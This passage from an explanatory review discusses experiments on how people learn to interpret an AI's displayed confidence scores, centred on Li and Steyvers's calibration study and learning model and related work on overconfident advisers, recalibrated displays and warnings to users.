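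The reversed group had to learn a falling relation and, like participants in the older experiments, started slowly. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they judged more than 60 percent of the last 20 trials correctly. By this standard, 44 percent of the reversed group did not learn, compared with less than 15 percent in each of the other groups.

The 44 percent figure is rough, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way if the four groups were equal in size. Someone who guessed throughout would have a 13 percent chance of being counted as a learner, and someone with a true accuracy of 70 percent would have a 23 percent chance of not being counted as one. The figure also doesn't separate people who would never have learned the relation from people who needed more than 50 trials.

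Still, the average of 69 percent combines two very different groups. If the non-learners were right half the time, the learners must have averaged about 84 percent, almost as high as the average in the other conditions. The non-learners had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign without learning to treat it as a bad one.

### How one error changes the whole curve

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model of what each participant believes about the AI. It uses log-odds, which are the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The log-odds are 0 for a chance of 50 percent, about 1.39 for 80 percent and −1.39 for 20 percent. If $c$ is the displayed confidence and $v$ is the accuracy the participant expects, then

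$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept $b$ is the participant's general trust in the AI, and the slope $w$ is how strongly the displayed confidence affects expected accuracy. Someone who takes confidence at face value has a $b$ of 0 and a $w$ of 1. A negative $w$ means the person expects the AI to be less accurate when it shows higher confidence.

After each trial, the participant compares the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the accuracy they expected. Both parts of the belief then change in proportion to the error:

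$$\text{change in } b = \alpha_b\,(g - v)$$

$$\text{change in } w = \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ can differ between people, and between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

According to the model, participants started with an average $b$ of 0.60 and an average $w$ of 0.69. Suppose a person with these values sees 80 percent confidence and the AI turns out to be wrong. With both learning rates at 0.2, $b$ falls to 0.43 and $w$ to 0.46. The accuracy the person expects at 80 percent confidence drops from 83 to 75 percent. At 20 percent confidence, it rises from 41 to 45 percent, although the person has not just seen an answer at that level. The ALM network would have changed its predictions only for confidence levels near 80 percent.

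On average, the starting values fit the rising relation that people expect from other cues. But the starting slopes had a standard deviation of 1.8, so if they followed a bell curve, as the model assumes, about a third of participants started with a negative slope.

By the last trial, the average slope had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the standard, overconfidence and underconfidence groups. It had fallen to −1.2 in the reversed group, where learners averaged −2.15 and non-learners 0.01. General trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 in the overconfidence group and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 in the underconfidence group.

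People in the overconfidence group lost general trust faster after the AI's errors (learning rate 0.46) than they gained it after its correct answers (0.29). The underconfidence group showed the opposite pattern. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that reveal the AI's particular bias. But they estimated the learning rates separately for each group, so the model doesn't predict how quickly people would learn about a new AI.

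The model also estimates expected accuracy from yes-or-no judgments, because participants never gave a percentage. Under the model, someone who expects 80 percent accuracy answers "correct" on 80 percent of such trials. The estimated curve would therefore be too steep for a person who believed the AI was 80 percent accurate and sensibly answered "correct" every time, and too flat for a person who knew the curve but applied it inconsistently. The results are strong evidence that people found a good cutoff, but weaker evidence that they learned the AI's accuracy at each confidence level.

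### What did the overconfident AI's curve look like?

The way Li and Steyvers generated the confidence scores determines the AI's true calibration curve. Let $x$ be the log-odds of the displayed confidence. In the overconfidence group, $x$ followed a bell curve with a mean of 2 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Right and wrong answers were equally common, so the odds that an answer was right are the height of the first bell curve at $x$ divided by the height of the second:

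$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/(2 \times 0.5^2)}}{e^{-x^2/(2 \times 0.5^2)}} = e^{8x-8}$$

At a confidence of 70 percent, $x$ is 0.85 and the odds are about 0.29 to 1, which is an accuracy of 23 percent. At 80 percent, $x$ is 1.39 and the odds are about 22 to 1.

| Confidence before rounding | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | under 0.1% | 1% | 23% | 96% | over 99.9% |

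This is a threshold relation: accuracy rises almost entirely between 60 and 80 percent confidence. Rounding changes the relation only slightly, making accuracy about 26 percent for answers displayed at 70 percent confidence and 95 percent for those displayed at 80. Only about 6 percent of the answers were displayed at 70. At every other level, the AI was either right at least 95 percent of the time or wrong at least 95 percent of the time, so a single outcome was usually enough to tell whether answers at that level were mostly right or mostly wrong.

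The results add to the limited evidence on how people learn sudden thresholds. Most people handled this jump well within 50 trials, although it was much sharper than the S-shaped curves in the older experiments. They probably treated the task as sorting answers into two groups.

The AI was overconfident on average, with a mean displayed confidence of about 68 percent and an accuracy of 50 percent. All of this overconfidence came from answers with displayed confidence below about 76 percent. Above that level, the AI was right more often than its scores indicated. An AI that was overconfident in its highest scores would show the opposite pattern, and participants who had learned to trust only high scores would be hurt by relying on them.

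### What the model can't represent

The true curves in the other three groups have log-odds of $8x$ (standard), $8x+8$ (underconfidence) and $-8x$ (reversed). All four curves are straight lines in log-odds, the only kind of relation the model allows, so the model's good fit to people's judgments can't show how people would handle another kind of relation.

The model can represent some overconfidence when displayed confidence is high. If $b$ is 0 and $w$ is 0.5, accuracy is 55, 60, 67 and 75 percent at displayed confidences of 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, so the shortfall grows from 5 points to 15. But with any positive slope, accuracy has to approach 100 percent as confidence does, so the model can't represent an AI whose accuracy levels off at 82 percent. It also can't represent an inverted U, because its curve always rises, always falls or stays flat.

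Someone who learned in this way would misjudge the earlier invented AI, whose accuracy fell to 65 percent at its highest confidence level. If that level is displayed as 99 percent instead of 100, to keep the log-odds finite, the best-fitting curve of the model's form is almost flat, with an expected accuracy between 72 and 74 percent at every level. A user who is right 75 percent of the time without the AI would conclude that it is never worth following, and would miss the whole available gain of 3.35 points.

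Li and Steyvers's task would also need a different reward to test whether people learn that the invented AI's accuracy drops at the highest confidence. The AI is right more than half the time at every confidence level, so participants who only judge whether it is correct should say "correct" every time. They would then score 73.3 percent, and noticing the drop would not raise their score. Noticing it would help only if they could choose another answer, such as their own.

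No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested an AI whose accuracy levels off or falls at its highest confidence, although one may exist. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) has the closest design. It simulated an AI whose accuracy fell steadily further below its displayed confidence as that confidence rose. For each of 30 two-choice science questions, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct one.

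The simulated AI displayed a confidence between 50 and 95 percent and then answered correctly with a lower probability, drawn at random from a triangular distribution. At a displayed confidence of $c$ percent, its average accuracy was

$$\frac{50 + 2c}{3}$$

This gives an accuracy of 70 percent at a displayed confidence of 80 percent, and 80 percent at 95. Accuracy rises in a straight line with confidence, but less steeply than it would under perfect calibration, and it falls 15 points short at the top of the range.

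Participants had little to gain from discovering that the AI's scores were exaggerated. They were right 67 percent of the time on their own, so they should have followed the AI when its confidence was above about 75 percent. Someone who took the scores at face value would have followed it above 67 percent instead, which would have lowered their accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The highest scores were the most exaggerated, but following the AI at those scores was still the right decision. Srinivasan and Thomason studied how users' trust affects their reliance on the AI, and whether well-timed explanations or pauses can prevent mistakes. Their design is a useful starting point for studying overconfidence at the highest scores, but the users would need to be more accurate than the AI at those scores.

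### When nobody says whether the AI was right

People do much worse without feedback. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its confidence averaged 60 percent for one group, 70 for another and 80 for the third.

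After ten photographs, 26 percent of the people with the overconfident AI recognized it as overconfident, less than the 33 percent or so that random guessing among the three options would have produced. Most people thought the AI's confidence was appropriate. In the next 30 tasks, the misuse rate, which reflects how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, was 41 percent with the overconfident AI and 28 percent with the well-calibrated one. The overconfident AI raised people's accuracy by 7 points, and the well-calibrated one raised it by 12.

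The researchers never told these participants which answers were correct, in the first ten tasks or the next 30. The participants could only compare the AI's answers with their own, which were right about 65 percent of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's and spread evenly over the wrong cities, they would agree with a 70 percent accurate AI on 51 percent of the photographs and with an 80 percent accurate AI on 56 percent, a difference of about half a photograph in ten.

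So this experiment doesn't contradict Li and Steyvers. It shows that when people can't check an AI's answers, they assume its confidence is about right. Users who accept answers without checking them are in the same position.

### Watching advisers before relying on them

Seeing outcomes alone may not be enough to teach people this correction, though. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, found no correction for biased confidence even after giving people plenty of feedback about two advisers. The 60 participants believed the advisers were other people. In each of 120 trials, they saw both advisers say which of two pictures contained a certain alien and mark their confidence on a slider, and then saw the correct answer. Every 30 trials, they also saw each adviser's number of correct answers and average confidence.

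Participants then placed 60 bets based only on the advisers' answers, which always disagreed, and got no further feedback. In the main task, the two advisers were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other was consistently underconfident or overconfident by about 15 points. A participant who corrected for this should have preferred an underconfident adviser even when it was up to 15 points less confident than the calibrated one. They should also have preferred the calibrated adviser even when it was up to 15 points less confident than an overconfident one.

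On average, participants did not correct for either adviser's misleading confidence. With the overconfident adviser, the average participant switched when the two confidences were about equal, as if both scores meant the same thing, though individuals varied widely. With the underconfident adviser, participants adjusted slightly in the wrong direction, favoring the calibrated adviser even when it was about 4 points less confident.

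This failure is more surprising given the results of a comparison task in which the two advisers were equally confident but one was more accurate. Participants should again have allowed for a difference of 15 points, and they allowed for about 13. They evidently noticed how often each adviser was right and used that knowledge, but they didn't do so when the advisers were equally accurate and differed only in how confident they sounded.

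Li and Steyvers's participants may have done better because they learned about one AI instead of two advisers, saw numbers instead of a slider, and got feedback on their own judgments. Their mistakes also had larger consequences. Taking the overconfident AI at face value meant being wrong on a quarter of the trials, whereas correcting the advisers' confidence would have changed the best choice on only about a third of the bets. Like Li and Steyvers's participants, a typical chatbot user deals with one AI, but the bias they need to notice may be closer in size to the one Stanciu and Fiser's participants missed.

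### Correcting the display

If users don't correct the confidence scores, the AI's designers could do it for them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this with rain forecasts and loan applications. Each participant saw 20 predictions and learned the outcome of each. In the rain task, 150 people rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and in the loan task, 175 rated how likely they would be to approve a loan.

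Recalibrating the scores reduced the expected calibration error from 9 points to less than 1 for rain and from 6 points to less than 1 for loans. It barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions, and it did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the AI. The original errors were small, so participants would have had trouble noticing them in 20 cases.

Participants did notice when the displayed probabilities were unrelated to the outcomes, which the researchers chose at random for one group. This group reported the least trust, and its decisions followed the display significantly less closely than those of a group that saw similar probabilities with real outcomes. As with Stanciu and Fiser's advisers, people responded to whether the predictions came true but not to a modest error in the stated confidence.

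People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so Nizri and colleagues also tried exaggerating the calibrated probabilities to compensate. Exactly reversing their formula for this tendency would display a true 80 percent as 91 percent, and a true 90 percent as 97 percent. In both tasks, people's decisions followed the displayed probabilities more closely with this correction than with calibration alone.

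This doesn't show that people made better decisions, because the researchers measured how closely actions matched the predictions, not how often people avoided rain or bad loans. Exaggerating the scores also spreads them out, which can raise a correlation by itself. The correction deliberately makes the high scores overconfident, so it would be risky for users who do take the scores at face value.

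There is some evidence that exaggerating an AI's confidence can also improve decisions. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and others in which people became more accurate when the AI's stated confidence was higher than it should have been. This can happen when people would otherwise ignore too much good advice. The finding does not justify exaggerating the scores of answers that users would do better to reject.

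Designers can also adjust the AI's confidence to fit what the user already knows. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did this in their card game, which improved final guesses by only about 2 points. They suggest that a finer adjustment, or more data to base it on, would help more. They also suspect that players who got misleading advice could learn when to trust their own judgment instead if they played more than 24 rounds.

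A corrected display may even have a drawback. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the chance that a blood cell was cancerous. They practiced 100 times with an AI that was about 94 percent accurate, then worked without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0 or 100 percent, and a third saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers.

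Only the people who had seen the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. They had started out far too sure of their own answers and became less sure in general, but they didn't learn which cells to be less sure about. This suggests that people pick up an AI's general level of certainty, so an overconfident AI could mislead users about their own accuracy as well as its own. The experiment doesn't test whether people can learn how reliable the AI's confidence is, because participants saw no correct answers while practicing with it.

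### Telling users about the error

Another option is to leave the scores unchanged and show users the AI's calibration curve, or its past accuracy beside each score. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this improves decisions. The closest is a second experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, who told 126 new participants at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also showed participants the correct answer after each of the first ten photographs, and then told them how accurate the AI had been overall. Participants got no feedback in the next 30 tasks.

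This time, 74 percent of those with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, up from 26 percent. The improvement must have come mainly from the warning, because ten outcomes give very little evidence of a 10-point gap.

The warning reduced misuse of the overconfident AI from 41 to 32 percent, but people also rejected more of its correct advice. With the warning, the AI's help raised their accuracy by 8 points, which was not significantly different from the 7 points without it. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence scores, although its answers were as accurate as before.

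The warning's wording may have encouraged this overreaction. The researchers explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90 percent confidence but is right 70 percent of the time, which is twice the real gap. They also didn't tell people at which confidence levels the AI's advice was still worth following. People took the overconfident AI's advice 46 percent of the time after the warning, compared with 70 percent without it and 57 percent for a well-calibrated AI with the same accuracy.
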